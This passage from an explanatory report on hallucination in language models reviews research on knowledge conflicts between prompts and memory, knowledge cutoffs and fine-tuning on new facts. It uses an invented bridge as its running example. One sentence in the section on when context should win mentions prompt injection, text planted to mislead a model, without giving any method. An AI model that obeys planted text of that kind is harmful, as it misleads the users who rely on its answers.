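These scores are weak evidence of a general cure for hallucination because the team trained the models on PopQA questions and answers before testing them on PopQA. They mainly show that the method makes models retain facts they have been given. The method also lowered the smallest Qwen3 model's score from 71.8 to 66.1 per cent on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and from 83.6 to 81.0 per cent on school mathematics, although the model improved on a harder mathematics test. The team describe this as no noticeable decline, which understates the losses, but conventional fine-tuning did far more damage, reducing the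 school mathematics score to 0.5 per cent.

### Choosing which facts to teach

In the most successful of these experiments, the researchers knew which facts the test would cover. Lin and colleagues picked articles that contained the answers, and the PretrainRL team trained models on the answers themselves. A company can do something similar for its product manuals, or a hospital for its treatment guidelines. The developer of a general chatbot can't predict every rare fact that users will ask about, such as which foundry supplied the Tellin Bridge.

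Teaching a model every recorded fact is not a practical alternative. Li cites a 2024 estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. Some models are already that large, but Wikidata leaves out most of what appears in council reports, local newspapers and company records. A model would need to see each of those facts many times too, which would leave a smaller share of training for everything else.

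Repeating or rewording a source also reinforces its claims, whether or not they are true. Generating a hundred study texts from the travel site will strongly reinforce the wrong opening date for the bridge, 1913. Checking facts is more practical here than in a web corpus because someone has already chosen a limited set of documents. Correcting an error in a document before generating the study texts keeps it out of all hundred.

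## Does cleaner data make a model more willing to follow the text it is given?

Teaching a model a fact more thoroughly could make parametric knowledge bias worse. The more often the training data mentions the old toll on the Tellin Bridge, the less likely the model may be to follow a council notice in its prompt that abolishes the toll.

The bias matters because developers put documents in the prompt largely to fill gaps in a model's knowledge or update what is out of date. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore such documents when they contradict what the models learned in training.

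### Swapping a name in a passage

To measure the bias, researchers need questions for which a model's memory and its prompt give different answers. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to make them automatically. In one example, the question is who the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage says that it declared war on Germany in April 1917. The researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" throughout the passage, so a model that follows it should answer "Taiwan", but the model still answered "Germany".

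They summarised the results as a memorisation ratio,

*M* = *o*/(*o* + *s*),

where *o* is the number of questions on which the model gives the original answer and *s* the number on which it gives the substitute.

Most of their tests used T5, an older Google model, fine-tuned to answer questions from retrieved passages. Depending on the test set, a version trained on real search queries gave the original answer up to 20 per cent of the time, and one trained on questions about news stories did so up to 75 per cent of the time. Larger models relied on memory more. On questions whose answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data, the ratio rose from below 15 per cent for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50 per cent for one with 11 billion.

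When the fine-tuning passages were less relevant to the questions, the model learned to ignore them and relied more on memory. It relied on memory less when every passage contained the answer. Cleaner data did help here, but "clean" meant that each passage agreed with the answer it was paired with, and the passages didn't have to be true. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the fine-tuning data and treated the swapped name as the correct answer, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent.

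The memorisation ratio leaves out answers that match neither the original nor the substituted name, and these were common. When a passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", one model answered "the oiled bird". *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can mean either that the model follows the passage or that it never knew the original answer. More evidence in the prompt does not remove the bias completely. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), the ratio was still between 2 and 15 per cent after researchers had changed the answer in every retrieved document.

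Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models prompts that state a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for the capital of that country. They paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of the others, which gave 62,992 prompts. They used mainly the Pythia models because anyone can search the 210 million documents in the Pythia training corpus. The more often a country appeared in that corpus, the more likely the models were to ignore the prompt and give the real capital. Larger models were also more likely to do so.

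A common false answer, such as Beijing, was less likely to replace the real capital than an obscure one, such as Palikir. Longpre and colleagues had found the opposite when the answers were people: their model gave famous substitutes more often than obscure ones. So the fame of the subject seems to predict whether a model follows the text more reliably than the fame of the false answer does.

### Accepting a conclusion because it is familiar

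Memory can also affect a model's judgement of what a text implies. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models a premise and asked whether a conclusion followed from it. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports the conclusion that he is a politician from Texas. They then replaced such premises with random ones about the same names, such as "George Bush resided in Texas", so that the conclusion no longer followed.

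They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true, to test what it had already learned in training. When a model had answered yes, it was about twice as likely to label a random premise as supporting that conclusion (1.9 times for LLaMA 65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM 540B). About 10 per cent of the random premises happened to support their conclusions, so some of the apparent errors were correct answers.

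Names seem to trigger a model's recall of its training data. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3 per cent of valid arguments with their original names, but only 55.3 per cent when McKenna and colleagues replaced those names with other common ones, and 66.5 per cent when they used rare ones. The logic was the same each time, so a model that reasoned from the text alone would have scored the same. LLaMA and PaLM also showed the bias without any post-training, which suggests that it comes from pretraining.

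Removing falsehoods from the pretraining text would do little to make a model follow the text it is given. A model that has learned the true statement "Google owns YouTube" may accept that it follows from almost any statement about the two companies. McKenna and colleagues give the example of a model that answers staff questions from a company's HR rulebook. The model might present a rule from elsewhere in its training data as the company's own.

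### Does the bias grow with model size?

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the capitals test, and added five other kinds of fact, on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families, with up to 32 billion weights. The table shows how often the models gave the memorised answer when the prompt contradicted it, and how strongly this correlated with model size. A correlation of 1 would mean that a larger model always relied on memory more than a smaller one, and 0 would mean no relationship.

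| Kind of fact | Answers from memory | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Official language of a country | 58% | 0.43 |
| Capital of a country | 30% | 0.48 |
| Sport of an athlete | 22% | 0.80 |
| Author of a book | 18% | 0.81 |
| Headquarters of a company | 7% | 0.77 |
| Founder of a company | 7% | 0.81 |
| All six | 24% | 0.53 |

Part of this trend reflects how many of the tested facts the models had learned. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights could not name the author of any book in the test, even without misleading text in the prompt, so they had no memorised answer to give instead of the one in the prompt. Models with at least 1.4 billion weights gave the correct answer for 85 per cent or more of the capitals and official languages, and the correlations were weakest for these two kinds of fact.

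Small models appear willing to follow their context partly because they copy words from it without processing its meaning. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed the statement to say that the capital of Poland is *not* London, and did the same for other countries, the smallest Pythia model still favoured the false city in 97 per cent of prompts. The largest favoured it in 9 per cent, down from 51 per cent without the "not".

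This may help explain a result that goes the other way. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which the examples in the prompt label positive texts as negative and negative texts as positive. On film reviews, small models consistently kept to the usual labels, while large ones often followed the examples. In this test, the model has to work out a rule, not just copy a name from the prompt.

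The bias was usually stronger for familiar subjects, as Yu and colleagues had found. Pythia 12B gave the memorised capital in 11 per cent of prompts about the least-mentioned tenth of countries and in 75 per cent of those about the most-mentioned tenth. But the pattern was clear in only 17 of the 31 models, and the largest, Qwen3 32B, did not show it. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have learned even rarely mentioned countries well, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion. They also had to use general word counts to estimate how often each country appears in Qwen3's training text, which isn't public. A simpler explanation for Qwen3 14B is that it almost never gave the memorised capital in this test, so there was hardly any bias for familiarity to strengthen.

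Post-training had no consistent effect on how often the models answered from memory. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, it reduced such answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 points in the reasoning version of Ministral 3, but increased them by 20.9 points in the Ministral version tuned to follow instructions. These figures may not hold in ordinary use, because the researchers gave every model plain text without the chat format it was trained on. They also allowed only ten tokens for an answer, which left the reasoning models no room to reason.

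The wording of the prompt made the largest difference. Qwen3 14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt ended with an ordinary question, but gave it 95 per cent of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the same words about another country. Replacing the false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models follow the context more, by 1 to 57 points. An irrelevant paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, raised Pythia 2.8B's use of the false city from 29 to 93 per cent, but lowered it by 39 points in one of the Ministral models. A score from a single prompt therefore does not reliably predict how a model will treat a user's document.

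### What recent chatbots do

Recent chatbots usually accept a document when nothing else in the conversation contradicts it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five chatbots on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each prompt began with a false statement, such as the wrong director for a film. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 gave the false answer at least 94 per cent of the time, whether the subject was famous or obscure. Llama 4 Maverick gave it for 95 per cent of the obscure subjects but only 72 per cent of the famous ones.

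The models followed a false source less often when their own answer already appeared in the conversation and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed. Jeripity Venkata measured the fame of each subject by Wikipedia page views. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 95 per cent of obscure subjects but only 71 per cent of famous ones. The gap was between 21 and 31 points in every model except Gemini, where it was 1.5. Without any document, the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so many of the answers they replaced were already wrong.

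Explicit instructions had the largest effect on whether models followed the document. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, they almost always gave its false answer. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini followed the document in only 6 to 12 per cent of cases, but Llama did so in 51 per cent and DeepSeek in 71 per cent. McKenna and colleagues had found that telling older models to ignore what they remembered made little difference.

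Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagreed about how often models fail to follow the text they are given because the studies mixed up three situations: a document on its own, a document that conflicts with an answer the model has already given, and a task that specifies which source to trust. The results support treating these situations separately, and suggest that the best recent models ignore a clearly relevant document less often than older tests imply.

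### Training data that teach a model to use its context

None of these tests shows what in the training text makes a model favour one source over the other. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*. They trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and degree subject. They kept another 50,000 people out of the training data.

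The researchers tested whether a model could recall facts about people from its training data, and whether it could find facts about an unfamiliar person in a prompt that also described two others. They then gave it a paragraph with wrong details about someone in the training data, to see whether it would answer from the paragraph or from what it had learned in training.

In the first corpus, each document described a person only once. The models learned to recall the facts but never learned to use a paragraph in the prompt, because in training no earlier part of a document helped to predict the next fact.

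In the second corpus, each document described three people twice, in different words, with the six paragraphs shuffled. A model has to recall someone's university at the first mention but can copy it from earlier in the document at the second. Models trained on this text learned to copy first and to recall later. They then followed the prompt almost regardless of the facts they had learned. Without a paragraph in the prompt, they gave the correct fact a probability of 99.8 per cent, but when a paragraph contained wrong details, they repeated them.

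Kim and colleagues then added contradictions to the documents. Each fact in the first description of a person had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, while the second description gave the correct fact. Models trained on this corpus tended to follow the prompt at first and their own memory later. They switched because memory became slightly more reliable than the prompt. Copying from the first description gave the right answer only 99 per cent of the time, whereas by the end of training the models gave the correct fact a probability of 99.7 per cent from memory alone. With higher error rates, the switch came earlier.

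As a side effect, the models gradually lost the ability to use the earlier text, because the same people kept coming up and the models needed it less and less. By the end of training, they could find the right fact about an unfamiliar person only 31.5 per cent of the time. Their attention had moved from the relevant words in the paragraph to the person's name, where recall begins.

Making some people appear much more often than others prevented most of this loss. The researchers used a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common person appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Most people then appear too rarely for the model to learn them well, so it still has to use the earlier description.

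| Training documents | Finding facts about unfamiliar people in the prompt | When the prompt contradicts memory |
|---|---|---|
| Each person described once | Not learned | Memory |
| Each person described twice | Learned | Prompt |
| Described twice, with 1% errors | 31.5% correct at the end | Memory |
| Described twice, with 1% errors, some people far more common | 84.0% correct at the end | Memory for common people, prompt for rare ones |

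Kim and colleagues regard the last row as the desirable outcome, and it appeared only when the training text had all three supposed defects: repetition, contradiction and uneven frequency. With uneven frequency but no contradictions, the model followed the altered paragraph in 69.5 per cent of tests on the most common people and its memory in 19.5 per cent. With 1 per cent errors in the training text, the figures were 1.75 and 97 per cent. So in this experiment, cleaner data made the model far more likely to follow the text it was given, including text that was wrong.

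The balance is easy to upset. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the models' ability to use the prompt fell to 57.4 per cent, even when some people appeared more often than others. That ability also decayed when the differences in frequency were too small, while differences that were too large left most people appearing so rarely that the models never learned to recall facts reliably. Doubling the number of people to 100,000 in an error-free corpus had a similar effect, apparently because there were too many for the models to store.

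### Does the same happen in real pretraining?

Kim and colleagues looked for the same sequence in real models by testing copies of Pythia saved at different stages of training. Their version of the capitals test used invented countries to check whether a model could learn a capital from its prompt. As in the earlier experiment, the models learned to use the prompt before they learned to recall the facts. When the prompt conflicted with memory, the models favoured the prompt at first, then shifted towards memory as training continued. The largest models shifted the most. OLMo 7B developed in much the same way.

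This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The Pythia and OLMo corpora contain repetition, contradiction and uneven frequencies together, so nobody can tell from these models which one of the three caused the change. A better test would be to train models on versions of a web corpus that differ in only one of them.

The exact numbers deserve little weight because they vary widely between studies. Kim and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B gave the memorised capital in 87 per cent of conflicts, while Fouilhé and colleagues, using different prompts, found that it did so in about 34 per cent. The effect of post-training also varied. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 6.9B on a public set of instructions and responses, the share of answers from memory fell from 87 to 18 per cent. In OLMo 7B it fell from 55 to 21 per cent, whereas the instruction-tuned Ministral models had become more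 likely to answer from memory.

A little further training can change how much a model relies on memory rather than the text it is given. Kim and colleagues trained their small models for 500 more steps on documents about 1,000 people. Documents without contradictions made a model previously trained on contradictory text rely less on memory, while contradictory documents made a model previously trained on consistent text rely on it more. Developers may therefore be able to adjust this balance after pretraining, without rebuilding the corpus.

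### Would cleaning make models worse readers?

Kim and colleagues warn that aggressive deduplication and rebalancing could damage a model's ability to use both the text it is given and the knowledge it learned in training. The risk depends on the kind of cleaning.

The repetition in the experiment consisted of paraphrases within one document, which most deduplication software would not remove. Rewriting a corpus as isolated facts, such as the triplets from Google's Knowledge Graph, is riskier. Such a corpus resembles the experiment's documents that described each person once, and a model trained on nothing else might never learn to use its prompt.

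Correcting contradictions within a page should make a model follow its context more, if the result carries over to real text. But a filter that removes false pages would not target these contradictions. The travel site that dates the Tellin Bridge to 1913 probably gives that wrong year every time it mentions the opening. A model that copies the year from the top of the page will correctly predict it further down, so the page trains the model to rely on context. A local history that gives 1913 in the introduction and 1931 in the timeline trains the model to rely on context less, and a quality filter could easily keep that page. Contradictions between separate pages, which Pham and colleagues studied, don't teach a model whether to trust earlier text on the same page.

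Rebalancing would have to be extreme to do the damage it did in the experiment. The web will always contain people and places that rarely appear, so a model trained on it will always have some need to use the text it is given. The more likely problem is with facts that a developer chooses to repeat. In the experiment, the model ignored its prompt about the most common people. If a hospital repeatedly trains a model on its current treatment guidelines, the model may be less likely to follow next year's version when it appears in the prompt.

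Synthetic biographies leave out much of what a model could learn from real text. Kim and colleagues used models with only eight layers and documents made of stock sentences about four kinds of fact. Nothing about a description indicated whether it contained an error. On the web, a model could learn that a court judgment is more consistent than a forum post and rely on the two to different degrees. The experiment can't show whether models do this, or whether cleaning would help them do it.

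### When the context should win

A model should follow the text it is given in some cases but not in others. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football World Cup, which Argentina held from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final should accept a prompt that reports the result. A model asked about a lease or an HR rulebook should also give the answer in the document, however unusual it is. But if a search brings up the travel site that says the Tellin Bridge opened in 1913, a model that has learned the correct year, 1931, should not repeat the error. Yu and colleagues add the case of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a prompt to mislead the model.

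Models already ignore some nonsensical text. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number in a passage with the name of a person, place or organisation, the memorisation ratio was at least 83 per cent on questions like those in the fine-tuning data. This is a severe bias by the usual measure, but a human reader would also ignore a passage that gave the date of a war as "the United Nations". A method that reduced the ratio to zero would also remove this protection against nonsensical text.

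The user can sometimes solve this by telling the model which source to trust, as Jeripity Venkata did. That works for a lease, where the user wants to know what the document says, but less well for a web search, where the user may not know whether the page is reliable.

Kim and colleagues favour a model that relies on what it learned in training when it is confident and on the prompt when it isn't. Such a model would keep a well-learned fact despite the travel site's mistake, but it would also reject the council's notice, because it would be very confident of the two-crown toll after training on hundreds of pages that gave that figure. Confidence can't separate the two cases, since in both the prompt contradicts something the model learned well. The publisher and date of each text could, because the council sets the toll and issued its notice after all those pages were written.

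## Can new data keep a model up to date after its knowledge cutoff?

A corpus can be entirely accurate when training starts and still lead a model to give false answers later. Pages that gave the Tellin Bridge's toll as two crowns were right until the council abolished the toll, so a filter for false statements would have kept them all before then. The knowledge cutoff is the date a model's training text ends, and any later change can make something the model learned correctly false.

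On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces and centrally run cities into 34, and Binh Duong province became part of Ho Chi Minh City. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested language models on this reform. When the prompt gave no date, 12 of 16 models used only the old map in 89 to 100 per cent of their answers about administrative units that the reform had merged into others. Most of the models that had learned about the reform from new data still answered this way unless the question mentioned it, possibly because so much more text describes the old map. The other four models, three of them recent versions of Claude, used only the old map in 6 to 70 per cent of answers. Their range fell to 0 to 38 per cent when the developer's instructions gave a date after the reform.

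*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of error about events after the cutoff. In stale recall, the model gives an answer that used to be true, such as two crowns for the toll that has since changed. In confabulation, it makes up an answer that was never true, such as five crowns. Stale answers can be harder to catch, because a user who checks an old web page will find the same figure. A model may also rely on a stale fact without stating it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) gives the example of health advice based on recently outdated medical knowledge.

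### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually publish a single cutoff date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) compared it with the "effective cutoff", the date of the version of a source that a model's knowledge matches best. They collected monthly versions, from April 2016 to April 2023, of the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles. They then measured each model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts a text, on each month's versions and took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

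Pythia and two other sets of models trained on the Pile dataset best matched Wikipedia articles from March 2020, the date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama models best matched articles from mid-2019, even though they had trained on a copy from March 2023.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data for text resembling the articles. In the RedPajama data, over 80 per cent of the matching documents were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, whose collections include many much older pages, so a collection from 2023 can contain Wikipedia text from 2016. Deduplication had missed many of these copies, some of which differed only in their spacing or citation numbers. The developers of the Falcon models had excluded wikipedia.org from their web data, but copies of its articles on other sites remained.

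Deduplication can make a model's knowledge older. The Pile deliberately repeats its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When developers trained a version of Pythia on a deduplicated Pile, the effective cutoff moved back because deduplication had removed the extra copies but left older ones from the web. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing which copy to keep. *RedPajama* (2024) deduplicated the second version of its dataset from the newest web collection to the oldest, so the newest of several matching copies should survive. This doesn't help when the software fails to recognise two versions of a page as copies.

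Perplexity is only indirect evidence of what a model will answer, but direct tests on dated facts also find large gaps between stated and actual cutoffs in at least some models. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found that GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, as OpenAI states, but that Llama 3.3 70B's ended ten quarters before its stated cutoff. Asking a model what it knows is not a reliable substitute for such tests. Two Qwen models claimed to know about 70 per cent of the facts but got only 36 to 37 per cent right, when guessing would have scored 27 per cent.

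The stated cutoff date can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that a model's knowledge may extend up to a few months past it. Sometimes no single date fits everything a model knows. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested OLMo 2 models on 18 recurring facts, whose answers depend on the year. Some answers were current at the cutoff, while others were correct only for earlier years.

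### Recording when a fact was true

Developers could also attach dates to the training text. A model that has learned "in 2024 the toll was two crowns" can still give a true answer after the council abolishes the toll. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes several attempts at this, including a 2022 method by Dhingra and colleagues that gave the model a timestamp along with the text it had to predict.

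*TiMoE* (2025) instead trains a separate part of the model, called an expert, on text from each period. When a question comes with a date, the system switches off every expert trained on later text and combines the rest. Developers can add an expert for a new period without processing the old text again. But the older experts stay active for questions about the present, so the combined answer could still reflect the old toll.

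Ordinary models already connect some facts to dates. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, found attention heads that respond to phrases such as "In 2004". Disabling those heads made the models worse at recalling facts tied to a particular year, but they recalled unchanging facts about as well as before. Training on text labeled with dates might strengthen such connections, if the dates are right. The date when Common Crawl collected a page is a poor guide to when its text was written, as the old copies of Wikipedia show. Even perfect dates could only stop a model from presenting an old fact as current, and it would still need new text to learn the new fact.

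### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so it is an obvious way to add recent facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how adding new facts this way affects those a model can already recall. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions made from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company.

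First, they gave the model 170 tries at each question, using ten different prompts. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts, so a fall in accuracy meant the model had become worse at using what it already knew.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown examples did almost no harm. As the model went on to learn them, its accuracy fell. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship as

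accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*,

where *K* and *U* are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Learning unknown facts equal to a tenth of the set therefore costs about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that did not appear in the fine-tuning data.

The table shows the results when all the examples came from one category. The last two columns cover test questions that the original model had answered correctly with every prompt.

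| How the model had answered the fine-tuning questions | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, after 50 passes | Well-known facts, stopped early | Well-known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly with every prompt | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Correctly with some prompts | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Correctly only in random sampling | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
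| Never correctly | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping training early or removing the unknown examples. They also tested changing the answers in those examples to "I don't know". With a training set that was half unknown, the resulting model answered 56 to 59 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right, and its accuracy did not drop during long training. All three remedies can help a developer teach a model how to answer questions, but they can't update it because the model never learns the new facts.

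In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it gives the kind of answer used in its unfamiliar training examples. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions and arranged for the correct answer to the unfamiliar ones to be B half the time and C the other half. As new questions became less familiar, the model's answers moved towards the same even split between B and C.

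The same thing happened with abstention. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When Kang and colleagues gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning a model on this month's news teaches it some of that news, but may therefore also teach it to invent plausible news when someone asks about an event it missed.

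Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, tried to prevent this by separating facts from skills. Their method, Prereq-Tune, uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The developer first trains one set of added weights on the facts in the training examples, then, with those weights in place, trains a second set on the task, such as writing a biography. Because the model has already learned the facts, the second stage should not teach it to guess. The developer then discards the first set and keeps the second.

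The training examples can even describe invented people, as they did for the two longer tasks in the table. The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 (8 billion weights).

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Prereq-Tune |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, share of claims correct | 32.7% | 45.3% |
| Medical summaries, share of claims correct | 69.9% | 74.4% |
| Short questions, share answered correctly | 46.4% | 47.9% |

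Prereq-Tune made fewer claims per biography (16.0 against 20.8), which tends to raise accuracy, but it still did best when the researchers compared models that made similar numbers of claims. More than half the claims in its biographies were wrong, and Liu and colleagues say that it does not eliminate hallucination.

Discarding the facts also means that Prereq-Tune does not update a model, but one of its tests suggests a way to do so. The researchers trained two new sets of fact weights on conflicting facts about the same invented people. With either set plugged in, the model gave the matching answer about 95 per cent of the time. A developer might therefore be able to swap in a new set of facts every month. But the original model had learned nothing about these people, whereas it would already give a firm answer for the toll on the Tellin Bridge.

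### Which results have held up?

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* found the same harm in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion weights. When all the training examples about one kind of fact, such as what people studied at university, were new, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. Even a small number of new facts did serious harm if the training set contained no known facts of the same kind. The models also paid less attention to the name in the question. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of that attention and reduced the errors. A developer who adds new tolls for some bridges should probably include some unchanged tolls too.

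Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the harm in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, but found it largely avoidable. They trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 points from its peak. They then used self-distillation, which saves a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts and penalises later versions for departing from that copy's output probabilities. This reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning.

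They also investigated the cause by teaching a model invented places and the countries they belonged to. Some places had city-like names, such as Bergadena, while others had random codes. Accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points after the model learned a million new places with city-like names, but by at most 4 with random codes. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for a similar name, such as Milan, towards Greece. A lack of space in the model would not explain the difference, because both sets should then have done similar damage. Most real updates concern people and places with ordinary names, so this interference is likely to be common.

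Self-distillation is the most promising of these methods for adding facts, because the model learns new facts and keeps the old ones. But the experiments tested facts the model had never been able to give, while most updates change a fact it already gives. To learn that the bridge is now free, the model has to replace an answer it gives confidently, and a penalty for departing from its earlier output may make that harder.

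### Adding one fact after another

A model also needs more than one update. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts to a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, one at a time. Most of the facts contradicted what the model had already learned. One was about a metal that melts when cooled. The researchers merged the changes from each fact into the model before starting on the next.

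They compared two kinds of training data. One repeated a single statement of each fact in two formats, and the other used 24 varied examples for each fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. After training on all 20 facts, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first 19, while the model trained on varied examples answered 46 per cent. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9 and 36.8 per cent.

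How the model had learned a fact made little difference to whether it retained that fact after later training. In a separate test, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more. When the later ten came as repeated statements, the model correctly answered 8 to 9 per cent of questions about the first fact, however it had learned that fact. When they came as varied examples, it correctly answered 44 to 48 per cent. Preparing one update carefully may therefore do little to protect it if a later update consists of repeated statements. The researchers did not control how much each kind of data changed the weights, so varied examples may have helped partly by changing them less.

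The model retained traces of the facts it had lost. When the model trained on repeated statements could no longer use a fact in any answer, the statement of that fact still kept a median of 69 per cent of its original rise in log-probability. About 70 per cent of the wrong answers contained a later fact, so newer facts seem to have interfered with older ones. The model's other abilities also suffered. After 20 facts taught with varied examples, its score on 100 general questions fell from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent, and keeping a model up to date would take far more than 20 facts.

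The stage at which an update arrives may matter too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, studied copies of OLMo saved at different points in pretraining. They treat each feed-forward layer as a store of memory vectors, which the layer mixes in different proportions for each input. If *p*ᵢ is the average share of vector *i* in the mix, the layer's knowledge entropy is

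*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

and the model's is the sum over all layers. It is high when the model draws on many vectors and low when it relies on a few. In both OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, it fell steadily during pretraining.

Kim and colleagues then trained the saved copies further on biomedical abstracts mixed with passages about invented subjects. Copies from late in pretraining learned less about those subjects and lost more of their performance on six general tests. Knowledge entropy correlated with learning at 0.94 and with forgetting at −0.96. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because anything that rises or falls steadily during pretraining would produce a similar correlation. The team got better evidence by boosting the least active half of the vectors in the final model. The model then learned more and forgot less, but still did worse than a copy from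 the middle of pretraining.

The copies saved around halfway through pretraining gave the best overall results after the extra training. A developer who plans regular updates could keep such a copy and train it on new text, but it would lack whatever the second half of pretraining would have taught it.

### What frequent retraining can and can't fix

Retraining from scratch avoids many of these problems, because old and new facts are mixed throughout the run and no update comes last. It also lets developers remove outdated copies of pages and attach dates to the rest. If they leave the old copies in, a model with a recent cutoff can still give the old toll.

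Even when the corpus includes a recent fact, outdated pages can outnumber the pages that state it. If a toll was abolished last week, the change may appear on one council page, while hundreds of older pages give the old price. Someone would first have to notice the change. A developer would then have to restate it many times, as with other rare facts, or remove the pages it contradicts.

Retraining also takes time. The larger Olmo 3 model took 56 days to train, so even if its data had included text up to the day training began, it would have been almost two months out of date when training finished. Testing and release add to the delay. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about ten months after its knowledge cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates, but the delay can't reach zero.

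Suppose a developer releases a new model every *T* months, each trained on text that ends *L* months before release. The latest model's newest training text is then between *L* and *L* + *T* months old, and *L* + *T*/2 on average. With a new model every six months and a two-month delay, the average is five months. Monthly releases would reduce it to two and a half. Twelve training runs a year at Olmo 3's estimated cost of $2.75 million each would come to $33 million, and the largest models cost far more to train.

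Even a model retrained every day would not know about a toll abolished this morning unless its prompt included the council's notice. But adding new information to the prompt may work least well for facts that change. Augenstein describes tests in which models were less likely to accept new information from the prompt about facts that change often than about facts that never change.

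## Can training data be prepared so that the model stores fewer facts?

A model that had never learned the old toll on the Tellin Bridge would have no stored figure to conflict with the council's notice. Most of the methods so far try to improve what a model stores, but a few research groups have tried preparing the training text so that the model stores less and has to get its facts from somewhere else.

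### Marking the facts in a sentence

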